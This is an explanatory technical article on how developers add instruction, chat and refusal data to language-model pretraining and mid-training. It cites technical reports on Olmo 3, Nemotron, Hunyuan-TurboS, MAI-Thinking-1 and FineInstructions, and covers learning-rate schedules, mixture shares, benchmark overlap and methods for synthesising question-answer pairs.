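# Mixing refusal, safety and instruction data into pretraining and mid-training

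## What is pretraining, and what is being added to it?

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage in training a large language model. Developers take a neural network with random settings and train it to predict text, one small piece at a time, over trillions of words of web pages, books, papers and computer code. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, in shorter stages, to be an assistant that answers questions, carries out instructions and refuses some requests, such as requests for help with fraud.

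Developers usually trained models on raw text first, then on instructions and refusals. Pretraining for many open models now also includes question-and-answer text, chat conversations and sometimes refusals, mostly near the end.

### Next-token prediction and the base model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares this forecast with the token that did come next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to it. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 50% after "The capital of France is", the loss at that position is 0.69. Had it given 1%, the loss would be 4.61. Over a text of T tokens the average is

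L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and after each batch of text an optimiser changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. Grammar, facts and styles of argument all help prediction, so the model picks them up. But the formula has no term for whether a text is true, helpful or decent. Per token, a forum insult counts as much as a chemistry textbook.

A base model is the model as it stands before any training as an assistant. Give it the line "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and it may well answer, since many web pages do. It may also continue with three more questions from a laundry FAQ. (Some released base models even refuse harmful requests.)

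### The learning rate, and why the end of training is special

The learning rate scales how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step, and developers vary it over the run. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular schedule. The rate climbs from near zero during a short warmup, stays constant for most of the run, and falls to zero over roughly the last 20%. Developers call this last phase the decay, the cooldown or annealing. The loss stays fairly high during the constant phase but drops sharply once the decay begins.

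That drop makes the decay an attractive place for a developer's best text, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that developers commonly add high-quality data there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, tested the combination while building Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They compared the warmup-stable-decay schedule with the older cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls for nearly the whole run, and tried each with and without extra curated text in the final 10% of training. The warmup-stable-decay run with curated text scored best. Under the cosine schedule, the same text made the score slightly worse. They conjecture that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the change. Four configurations are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that the value of late data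 depends on how high the learning rate still is when the data is added.

Data saved for late in training works best somewhat before the very end. Dremov and colleagues measured how well a finished model predicted the batches from its own training, and found that the last ones had almost no effect on it because the learning rate was close to zero by then. With a linear decay, the learning rate averages 0.5% of its peak over the final 1% of the cooldown.

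### Mid-training and post-training

Mid-training is a broader term for the last part of training before a model becomes an assistant, which uses a smaller and more selective data mixture. It usually includes annealing. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, such as code, mathematics or instructions, with ordinary pretraining text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. If it contains no ordinary pretraining text, they call it continued pretraining. In *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) include three changes in mid-training: better data, a falling learning rate, and training on longer documents so that the model can handle longer inputs.

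Pretraining uses far more data than the stages that follow it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, then 100 billion of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion of long documents. Olmo 3's pretraining follows a cosine learning-rate schedule, so its mid-training is a separate stage rather than the end of a single run. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* describes mid-training experiments that used 27 billion tokens. Even with so little data, mid-training changed more than 90% of the models' weights, while the reinforcement learning that followed changed about 5%.

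Post-training is everything after that. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example conversations. For Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues collected more than ten million instruction-response pairs, kept fewer than 100,000, and trained on them at a fiftieth of the peak pretraining learning rate. Preference training comes next. Developers supply a better and a worse response to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Li and colleagues built over 100,000 such comparisons, and one of their three aims was to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and is updated according to a score, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

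### What changes when a dialogue moves into the corpus

Suppose a user asks about a wine stain on a shirt, and an assistant recommends blotting it and soaking the shirt in cold water. Training on this conversation affects a model differently depending on the stage at which it is used.

Training runs on sequences of fixed length, so developers pack documents end to end until each sequence is full. Olmo 3's mid-training sequences hold 8,192 tokens, and the chat-style examples in its mixture average about 760, so one example fills roughly a tenth of a sequence. The rest might be unrelated documents, such as a geology paper or a Python file. Li and colleagues reset the attention mask at every document boundary, which stops the model from using one document to predict the next. Developers often pack SFT data too, but there the other documents in the sequence are also conversations. *A Sovereign,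 Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, describes packing conversations into sequences of 131,072 tokens with their boundaries intact. In pretraining, if dialogue makes up 1% of the mixture and a batch holds 4 million tokens (the size that Li and colleagues used), about 40,000 tokens in each update come from dialogue, and the other 3.96 million train the model to predict other kinds of text.

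Then there is the question of whose words count. A more general form of the loss gives each token a switch mₜ, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not:

L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

In pretraining, the switch is normally 1 for every token. *Instruction Pre-Training* (Cheng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) kept this setting when it added synthetic questions and answers to web text, so its models learned to predict the questions as well as the answers. SFT usually sets the switch to 0 on the user's words, which is called loss masking. Those words still serve as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In conversations with several turns, developers train on either every assistant turn or only the last, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

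Masking the prompt hardly matters for laundry advice, but it might matter for a refusal, because without masking the model trains on the wording of the harmful request as well as the reply that declines it. SFT conventionally masks the prompt, but some developers depart from this. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a model that learns by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and its SFT hides tokens in both the prompt and the response and trains the model to predict them.

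Formatting differs as well. A finished assistant relies on a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Ettinger and colleagues tried leaving those tokens in their mid-training data. The resulting base models kept emitting them, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When they kept the template but wrote its markers as ordinary text, the score was 46.02. They eventually dropped the template and separated the messages with blank lines. *FineInstructions* (2026) puts the plain words "Instruction:" and "Answer:" before each part.

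Finally, a pretraining document can contain both dialogue and ordinary prose. Cheng and colleagues put about five short question-answer pairs after the web text they concern. An SFT example, by contrast, generally begins with the user's message.

### Five kinds of added data

The names for this material overlap, and developers use them loosely. The examples below are invented; the data sets are real.

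| Kind | One-line example | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Task collection | A film review, the question "Is this review positive or negative?", and the answer "Negative." | Flan |
| Instruction-response pairs | "Explain in two sentences why bread rises", followed by the explanation. | The pairs of Cheng and colleagues; *FineInstructions* |
| Chat transcript | A user asks for a packing list for Norway, gets one, and asks for a shorter version. | UltraChat |
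| Refusal dialogue | Someone wants a message that will trick a pensioner out of her bank details; the reply declines, says why, and offers to draft a warning about such messages. | RefuseWeb |
| Moral-education prose | An article on how fraudsters exploit trust and what their victims lose. | Moral Education |

Task collections such as Flan are made by using templates to rewrite existing training and test sets for language tasks as requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned harmful web pages into refusal dialogues (RefuseWeb), then turned those dialogues into educational articles (Moral Education). The articles are safety data but not instruction data, because they contain no requests or responses.

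The share of instruction data in a mixture depends on what the developer counts as instruction data. In Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, the sources labelled "instruction" make up 6.1% of the tokens. Including the synthetic question-and-answer sources, which also pair questions with responses, raises the share to 20%.

### How much is one percent?

A hypothetical pretraining run of one trillion tokens, 1% of them dialogue, contains 10 billion dialogue tokens. An SFT set of 100,000 examples at 500 tokens each contains 50 million tokens, 200 times fewer. If loss masking excludes half of the SFT tokens from the loss, the ratio rises to 400.

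Real projects reach the larger number. Cheng and colleagues synthesised 200 million pairs of about 52 tokens each, or roughly 10 billion tokens. But the ratio is not fixed. The SFT corpus in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* holds about 25 billion tokens, and the model was trained on it for twelve epochs.

Percentages also depend on which training phase they are measured against. Olmo 3's mid-training takes 1.1% of its tokens from Tulu 3, a set of examples first made for SFT. That is 1.1 billion tokens, or less than 0.02% of the roughly six trillion used in pretraining and mid-training together. Token counts alone also don't measure influence, because a token seen at the peak learning rate changes the weights more than one seen during fine-tuning, while later training can undo the effects of earlier training.

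### Two reasons for adding it

One reason to add instruction data before post-training is to make models more capable. Fine-tuning on many different tasks helps models perform new tasks, and Cheng and colleagues wanted a larger gain than post-training alone could give. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data to prepare Olmo 3 for later training stages.

The other is safety. Maini and colleagues argue that refusal training after pretraining is superficial: the model has already absorbed harmful material, unlearning is very hard, and adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning on harmless data can break the refusals. They want the model to learn to refuse during pretraining.

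Evidence for either claim is not evidence for the other. If instruction pairs raise a model's mathematics score, it has become better at giving people what they ask for, including, perhaps, harmful things. A model that complies with fewer harmful requests after training on refusal dialogues may have learned to recognise harm, or just become worse at following requests of any kind. Null results do not carry over either. Liu and colleagues found that adding Flan before fine-tuning brought almost no benefit in models of up to a billion parameters, but they measured loss on code, mathematics, science questions, general instructions and web text. To find out whether refusal dialogues work, a developer has to test the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them.

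## Which open models say they train on instruction data before fine-tuning?

Tencent, NVIDIA, Bilibili, the Allen Institute for AI and several smaller groups state in technical reports that they train models on instruction data before fine-tuning. Some developers give a percentage, some list each data set with its token count, and Tencent says only "a substantial portion". Microsoft, by contrast, did not train MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, on instruction sets until post-training.

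### From task mixtures to the decay phase

The practice is older than chat assistants. In 2019, researchers at Google built T5, which treats every language task as turning one text into another, and pretrained its final versions on raw text mixed with labelled tasks such as translation and summarisation. In 2022, a group at Tsinghua University used existing data sets rewritten as prompts for about 5% of the training tokens of GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model. Both groups used collections of tasks with mostly short, fixed answers, before developers began including chat transcripts.

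By 2024, some developers had moved instruction data towards the end of training. MiniCPM's developers mixed fine-tuning examples into the decay phase of the warmup-stable-decay schedule they used for this family of small Chinese models. Li and colleagues later adopted this schedule for Index-1.9B. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had included multi-task instruction data when pretraining its Qwen2 models.

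### Annealing on instruction data

*Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reports that Tencent pretrained the model on 16 trillion tokens, then included instruction data in a further 300 billion tokens of annealing. The annealing mixture combined the best of the pretraining text with code, mathematics, science, synthetic samples and the instruction data, some of which had long worked reasoning. Tencent moved much of the instruction data forward from SFT so that it could do less instruction tuning later and leave the model more room to improve during reinforcement learning. It still fine-tuned on three million instructions afterwards.

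Tencent annealed on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and cutting a long reasoning example to that length could remove its answer. It therefore saved instruction examples that did not fit for the long-document phases that followed, which used 30 billion and then 20 billion tokens. Tencent also applied loss masking to some of the question-and-answer data, partly to keep the base model from starting to write test questions.

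*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller recipe for a much smaller project. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter model on computers that participants connected over the internet. After about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, they annealed it on 14.2 billion tokens. About 27% of these were instruction data, 25% ordinary web text to limit forgetting, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics. The instruction data came to about 3.8 billion tokens, or a third of one percent of all the tokens used before fine-tuning. The SFT stage that followed used 14.8 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as the instruction data in annealing.

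O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did not fine-tune their main models. They tested whether removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model ignorant of the subject. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data, which gave extra weight to "instructive" and specialised material. The team considered SFT unnecessary because they tested the models on single questions, which did not require a fluent chatbot. Whatever skill these models have at answering questions therefore comes from pretraining and annealing. The team also published the annealing data, so outsiders can count what is in it.

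Bilibili's Index-1.9B had a longer decay phase, 400 billion of its 2.8 trillion tokens, which included "a proportion" of instruction data. Li and colleagues don't give the figure for the released model. They used 7% in a separate test run of 200 billion tokens (50,000 steps of 4 million tokens each), but they don't say whether the released model used the same mixture. If its share was also 7%, its decay phase included 28 billion tokens of instruction data.

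Unusually, Bilibili also released a checkpoint from just before the decay phase and Index-1.9B-Pure, a version of the model trained in the same way but without instruction data. Other researchers can compare the model before the decay phase, after it, and after a decay phase on natural text alone. Bilibili had to filter instruction-like text out of the corpus to make Index-1.9B-Pure, so a corpus may contain instruction data even if nobody deliberately added it.

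### Published mixtures and very long runs

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models, included the instruction dataset Flan in the mid-training pool for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Flan accounts for 17.0 billion tokens of that pool, in 57.3 million documents of about 300 tokens each, according to the breakdown reproduced in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting whether a model trained on a particular text. The institute trained on samples of 50, 100 or 300 billion tokens from the pool. For all but the smallest model, it trained several versions on the same data in different orders and averaged them.

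For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused the Flan set but drew only 5.0 billion of its 16.8 billion tokens. Flan and Tulu 3 together make up the 6.1% of the mixture that they label as instruction data. Six sets of worked reasoning, which they list separately under "thinking", add another 6.65% and include reasoning traces from Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. A reader could fairly count these sets as instruction data too, since a reasoning trace is a long solution to a posed problem. Counting them would roughly double the share.

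NVIDIA treats instruction data as a regular part of pretraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists "synthetic SFT-style data" among thirteen categories of pretraining data, and divides it into general, science and code sets. The same three groups appear in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). For Super, NVIDIA also included data sets focused on reasoning. All four models train first on varied data and later on higher-quality data. The last phase begins 90% of the way through training for Nano 2, 94% for 3 Nano, 80% for Super and about 75% for Ultra. For Ultra, that is after some 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 5 trillion for the last phase, more than 300 times the size of Lidin and colleagues' entire annealing mixture.

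Other developers then reuse what NVIDIA publishes. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) itemises the annealing data of a model whose first phase took 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Under the heading "SFT" stand collections from NVIDIA's Nemotron series, most of which the developers used twice. Nine of them add up to 765 billion tokens with repeats:

- mathematics: 453 billion
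- code: 217 billion
- general instructions, chat and agentic tasks (in which a model uses tools): 93.5 billion
- science: 1 billion

Instruction data in this sense is mostly solved problems. The set made for instruction following and chat supplies only 3 billion of the 765 billion tokens. A further 212.5 billion tokens of synthetic programming questions and answers appear under code rather than SFT.

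| Model | Year | Phase and size in tokens | Instruction data | Format and refusals, as described with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues | 2024 | Decay, 400 billion | Share not given; 7% in a test run | Neither mentioned |
| OLMo 2, in *OLMo-Detect* | 2024 | Mid-training, samples of 50, 100 or 300 billion | Flan, 17.0 billion tokens in the pool | Flan's task templates |
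| *Hunyuan-TurboS* | 2025 | Annealing, 300 billion | "A substantial portion" of the instruction data | Neither mentioned |
| Deep Ignorance models, O'Brien and colleagues | 2025 | Annealing, 50 billion | Extra weight on "instructive" data | Data published for inspection |
| Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues | 2025 | Mid-training, 100 billion | 5.0% Flan, 1.1% Tulu 3 | Plain text, no chat template |
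| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 2026 | Pretraining, about 20 trillion | General, science and code sets; shares in a chart | No separate safety set |
| Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues | 2026 | Annealing, 14.2 billion | About 27% | Neither mentioned |
| German-English model, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* | 2026 | Annealing | At least 765 billion tokens with repeats, from NVIDIA's sets | Sets labelled by subject |

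The percentages in the table are hard to compare. Covenant's 27% is less text than Olmo 3's 6.1%, because Olmo 3's mid-training mixture is seven times as large.

### The opposite choice: MAI-Thinking-1

In a conference talk, *The Base Model is Dead*, Varun Singh (2026), who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, contrasted NVIDIA's approach with Microsoft's. NVIDIA moves data that used to belong to post-training into pretraining. According to Singh, Microsoft excluded synthetic data and the outputs of other language models from MAI-Thinking-1's training, and even filtered them out of the web pages it collected. Microsoft's own documents confirm this only for pretraining and mid-training.

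*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI trained the underlying base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code. The team added no text written by language models and used no open training data sets. It also excluded sites such as Hugging Face, where many developers publish their instruction data. Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same corpus, of which 55% were code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% everything else. Microsoft AI argues that a model learns skills faster by imitating another model, but that skills learned this way are less steerable and less robust.

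Microsoft AI still used language models to help choose the text. For some sources, a language model selected which passages to keep but could not add any words, and a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba helped to find near-duplicates. The team did not exclude questions and answers as such. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) mentions forums and community question-and-answer sites among the pages that the company crawled. The base model was therefore trained on many exchanges in which people asked for things and other people replied.

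According to the same summary, Microsoft used synthetic data in SFT and reinforcement learning. It generated this data with internal models, including checkpoints of MAI-Base-1, and used a safety-tuned internal model to produce examples of safety reasoning. Microsoft had used safety filters to remove some material from the pretraining corpus, but it only began training the model on how to respond to harmful requests in post-training.

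Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without synthetic instruction data, and the model scores 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model can therefore become a strong reasoner without such data in pretraining. But Microsoft AI did not train a second version with the data, so this one run can't show whether excluding it made later training slower or more expensive.

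Singh prefers to add the data early, partly because of how mixture-of-experts models such as MAI-Thinking-1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra process tokens. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Training encourages an even spread of tokens across the experts. If conversations first appear in post-training, the model may send too many of their tokens to the same few experts. Singh cites MAI-Thinking-1 as a case in which a change of data caused such an imbalance, and thinks earlier exposure would let the experts settle into stable roles. Singh bases this argument on experience as a practitioner, not on an experiment.

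### Shares that nobody can add up

Li and colleagues write that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data. Of the 23 entries for other developers' models in their benchmark table, they mark only six as having a fully disclosed training corpus.

The share of instruction data reported for one phase may also leave out instruction data used in another. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to reproducing the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra, describes a further phase of about 33 billion tokens for very long inputs. Its mixture contains questions about long documents, synthetic SFT-style examples of up to a million tokens, and some data from the previous phase, which may include more instruction data. The guide refers to a configuration file for that earlier blend. Such a file is a better source of exact weights than a report's prose, but readers still have to add up the instruction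 datasets across all phases.

Official disclosure forms reveal little about whether models train on instruction data before fine-tuning. Microsoft's data summary follows a standard form for models on the European Union market. The form has fields for crawlers, licences, user data and synthetic data, but none for training phases or mixture shares. The summary gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillions tokens". Microsoft AI cites "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons" for not naming all its data sets.

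### Overlap with benchmarks

Instruction data often has the same format as benchmarks, a question followed by a correct answer. The most obvious kind of overlap is a test question in the training data. Li and colleagues recall that the developers of Skywork, another Chinese model, suspected some models of training on GSM8K's training problems, or even its test problems, without saying so. Flan has a milder overlap by design, because it is a collection of rewritten data sets. A model that has seen thousands of examples from a task's training set has an advantage on the test set, even if no test question leaked.

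Developers can also write new questions for the skills that a benchmark measures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* mentions a synthetic collection intended to improve performance on factual recall, "moral scenarios" and multiple-choice questions. Moral scenarios is also the name of a subject in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. In one experiment, NVIDIA added another collection, which covers law, to the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano. The average score on a stand-in for LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The average doesn't show whether the model became better at law or better at questions in the style of LegalBench. Li and colleagues found in a controlled test that instruction data alone can raise exam scores enough to reorder a leaderboard.

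NVIDIA's training guide warns against adding data in the style of RULER, a test of how well models handle long inputs. Microsoft AI went further and removed known machine-learning data sets from its corpus. It also judged its data partly by how well the model predicts private texts, some of them commissioned from outside suppliers.

### Refusals that nobody chose to add

For safety, the most important missing detail is whether these instruction sets contain refusals. Tencent, Lidin and colleagues, and Li and colleagues don't mention refusals or safety dialogues when describing their late mixtures, though the mixtures may still have included them.

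Refusals can get into a general instruction set by accident. Developers often make such a set by sending many prompts to an existing assistant and storing its responses, including any refusals. These refusals are fluent, correctly spelled and of ordinary length, so a routine quality filter will probably let them through. A web crawl can also pick up refusals from pages where people have posted their chats with an assistant. Microsoft AI's filter against AI-written text should catch some of the refusals from web pages, although catching refusals isn't its stated purpose.

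Whether instruction data includes refusals depends on the set. Flan's tasks have fixed answers, so it should contain hardly any. Tulu 3 is an SFT set, and its published version includes safety examples, some of them refusals. Unless Ettinger and colleagues removed these examples, some are among the 1.45 million Tulu 3 documents in Olmo 3's mid-training, which make up 1.1% of the mixture.

Labels by subject don't show whether a dataset contains refusals. NVIDIA's "general" category could hold letters, recipes, refusals or all of them. The German-English model trained on 87.5 billion tokens from one such general set. If one token in a thousand belonged to a refusal, that would be 87.5 million tokens of refusals, more than an SFT set of 100,000 examples at 500 tokens each. Labels by origin would be more useful. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of Polish models,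 sorts instructions into organic, synthetic and converted ones, so a developer looking for stray refusals could start with the synthetic group.

Filters for dangerous content do not solve the problem either. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents containing terms from a list about hazardous biology. Their filter could well delete a refusal to explain how to modify a virus, because the refusal would contain such terms, but the filter would keep a refusal to help with fraud.

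Stray refusals in instruction data also affect research on safety data. Suppose a team trains one model with added refusal dialogues and one without, and trains both on the same general instruction set. If that set already contains thousands of refusals, the second model also gets some refusal training, so the experiment will probably understate the effect of refusal data. Researchers can check for refusals when developers have published their data, as they have for Olmo 3 and the Deep Ignorance models. Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" would find the most obvious cases. Finding refusals that change the subject or offer something safer would require a trained classifier or a human reader.

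## How are instruction-response pairs made from raw documents?

People have written far too few instructions by hand to fill a pretraining corpus. Dolly, written by employees of the software company Databricks, has about 15,000 examples, and No Robots has about 10,000. At 500 tokens per example, the two sets total about 12 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of a modest pretraining run of 100 billion. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) notes that writing more is expensive because instructions span many fields and good responses need experts.

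Web pages contain the facts for billions of answers, so developers use language models to generate questions and answers from them. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues kept each page and appended question-answer pairs about it. *FineInstructions*, released in January 2026, trains models only on the pairs.

### Questions appended to the page

For their method, Instruction Pre-Training, Cheng and colleagues first built a synthesizer, a model that reads a text and writes questions and answers about it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on existing data sets in which people had attached questions to a passage. These data sets are normally used to train a model to answer the questions, but Cheng and colleagues trained theirs to write both the questions and the answers, and computed the loss only on that output. They took up to 10,000 passages from each data set, which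 covered fiction, news, exams, encyclopedias and social media and included both free-form and multiple-choice questions.

One of the passages is a child's account of school clubs. Condensed, it runs:

> Helen loves books and wants to join the Reading Club, which meets on Wednesdays. Lily enjoys dancing. Nick likes computer games and finds drawing too hard. Mike wants to play football.

The passage comes with three instruction-response pairs. In the first, the question is "What club does Helen like?" and the answer is "Helen likes the reading club." The second question is how many friends the narrator describes, and the answer is four. The third is whether the narrator and the friends are smart, and the answer is "unknown".

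Cheng and colleagues tuned the synthesizer on sequences that each contained passages from a single data set, so it learned to continue in the style of the examples before it. In one sequence, a passage about Helen and her classmates is followed by one about Billy and Sara building a sandcastle, and both have short questions of the same sort.

On ordinary web pages, it then worked in rounds. In the first round, it read a page and wrote about five pairs. In the second, it read that page, its pairs and a new page, so the pairs it wrote for the new page tended to resemble the earlier ones. When joined, the two pages and their pairs form a two-shot example, which shows a model a kind of task done once before the task appears again. If the school story had been a web page, the pretraining document would have contained the whole story, the question about Helen's club and its answer, the other pairs,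 and then a second page and its pairs.

Cheng and colleagues converted 40 million of their 200 million pages in this way and left the rest unchanged. They also added the data used to tune the synthesizer, which was only 0.2 billion tokens, and repeated it four times.

### What the appended pairs gained

In models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, adding the pairs raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 45.1 to 46.6 at 500 million parameters and from 48.6 to 49.7 at 1.3 billion.

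At the smaller size, they also trained a control on raw text plus the data used to tune the synthesizer, without any synthetic pairs. It averaged 44.4, below raw text alone, but only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the three small models ranged from 46.8 to 62.0. Without BoolQ, the averages are 43.6 for raw text, 44.1 for the control and 44.7 with the pairs, so the tuning data alone produced nearly half of the gain of about one point. The small model trained with pairs also learned faster in later instruction tuning and kept a lead on the MMLU exam.

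The gains were larger when Cheng and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama3-8B, on specialist text. The runs with pairs and those on raw text both included general instructions. In biomedicine, the average score was 53.6 before the extra training, 58.4 after training on raw text and 61.3 after training on text with pairs. In finance, the scores were 70.1, 72.0 and 74.7. The much larger Llama3-70B scored 63.9 in biomedicine and 71.9 in finance.

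In finance, nearly all of the advantage over raw text comes from ConvFinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, where the score was 74.6 compared with 62.9 for raw text. Without ConvFinQA, the averages are 74.7 and 74.3. ConvFinQA was also one of the data sets used to tune the synthesizer. The general instructions in both runs included that tuning data, so the model trained on raw text had seen it too, but the synthesizer could write ConvFinQA-style questions for the whole financial corpus. In biomedicine, the advantage is spread over all five tests.

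Chaining the examples mattered a lot. When Cheng and colleagues generated pairs for each page separately, the average scores fell to 58.5 in biomedicine, about the same as training on raw text, and 73.1 in finance. Most of these tests put worked examples in the prompt, so part of the benefit may come from training on that layout.

### Templates from real queries

The question about Helen's club makes sense only next to the story, and *FineInstructions* cites it as an example of that weakness. Users rarely ask such questions. The team therefore started from 21.5 million queries that people typed into chatbots, search engines and forums or that came from existing instruction sets. After removing harmful queries and those that overlapped with common benchmarks, they had about 18 million.

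Llama-3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, turned 50,000 of these queries into templates by replacing specific details with labelled blanks. For each template it also wrote a short description of the documents that could answer it. The team then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on these examples to process the remaining queries with less compute.

They matched pages with templates using an embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings lie close together. They trained it to place each page near the descriptions of suitable documents. It produced six embeddings per page, one for the whole page and five for successive regions, so that the questions would cover more than the opening paragraph. The team then sampled from the templates that passed a similarity threshold, matching the proportions of short and long ones found in real chats.

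A model with 3 billion parameters then filled in the blanks and composed the answer. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the page. Another small model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those that scored at least 4.

Suppose someone once asked a chatbot, "Write a short text about my holiday for my English class." The template would be "Write a short text about TOPIC for my SUBJECT class." Matched with the school story, it would become "Write a short text about school clubs for my English class", and the answer would be most of the story, perhaps with a few introductory words. This invented example would train a model to write to order, whereas Cheng and colleagues' method uses the same story to train it to find facts in a text. If no template fits a page well enough, the template method makes no pair from it.

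### Pretraining on pairs alone

The team trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, using the same number of tokens for each method. For each page, they kept only as many pairs as fit within the page's length, about three on average. One comparison used the 23 billion tokens that Cheng and colleagues had published, repeated four times. The other used 300 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from NVIDIA, without repetition.

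MixEval collects questions from academic benchmarks. MT-Bench-101 has a language model grade answers to everyday requests out of ten, and AlpacaEval has a language model choose between two models' responses.

| Training data | Tokens | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | How often the judge preferred the *FineInstructions* model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 23 billion | 17.8% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Web text with pairs, Cheng and colleagues | 23 billion | 19.8% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
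| *FineInstructions* | 23 billion | 31.7% | 2.8 | |
| Web text | 300 billion | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased web text | 300 billion | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| NVIDIA's question-answer pairs | 300 billion | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| NVIDIA's full synthetic mixture | 300 billion | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| *FineInstructions* | 300 billion | 33.0% | 3.9 | |

The advantage on MixEval held at other sizes. Training on pairs instead of web text raised the score from 18.5% to 31.9% with 300 million parameters, and from 33.0% to 42.6% with 7 billion. On everyday requests, the advantage shrank as the models grew. The judge preferred the small model trained on pairs to its web-text counterpart 65.1% of the time, but the 7-billion-parameter one only 59.0%. On MT-Bench-101, the larger model trained on pairs scored slightly lower than its web-text counterpart, 4.3 against 4.4.

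These tests favour a model trained to answer questions. The web-text models were base models with no fine-tuning, and the team gave them the same "Instruction:" and "Answer:" prompt. At 300 billion tokens, the model trained on pairs scored only slightly higher than the web-text model on the TriviaQA part of MixEval (20.9% against 20.4%), but much higher on the MMLU part (45.2% against 28.0%, where guessing gives 25%). Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to use knowledge to answer questions, which ordinary fine-tuning also teaches. At 23 billion tokens, the model trained on pairs was also better at recall, scoring 13.2% against 3.2% on TriviaQA.

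*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, partly tests whether fine-tuning would close the gap. The team generated SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, mostly from Wikipedia articles, and trained models on it without any later fine-tuning. A 600-million-parameter SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, than two models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs and then fine-tuned on about 100 million tokens. But the models that generated SYNTH had been trained on a leading commercial-scale model's output, including its reasoning, while the fine-tuning data for the other two contained no reasoning traces. The SYNTH model's lead therefore combines the effect of the format with the effect of a strong teacher.

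### Which comparisons hold the generator fixed

The comparisons in *FineInstructions* have the same problem, because they use existing versions of the competing data sets, which different models generated. A tuned Mistral-7B generated Cheng and colleagues' pairs, whereas the generators used in *FineInstructions* were distilled from a 70-billion-parameter assistant. Cheng and colleagues' control accounts for the synthesizer's tuning data, but not for the knowledge that a 7-billion-parameter model may have passed on to much smaller models.

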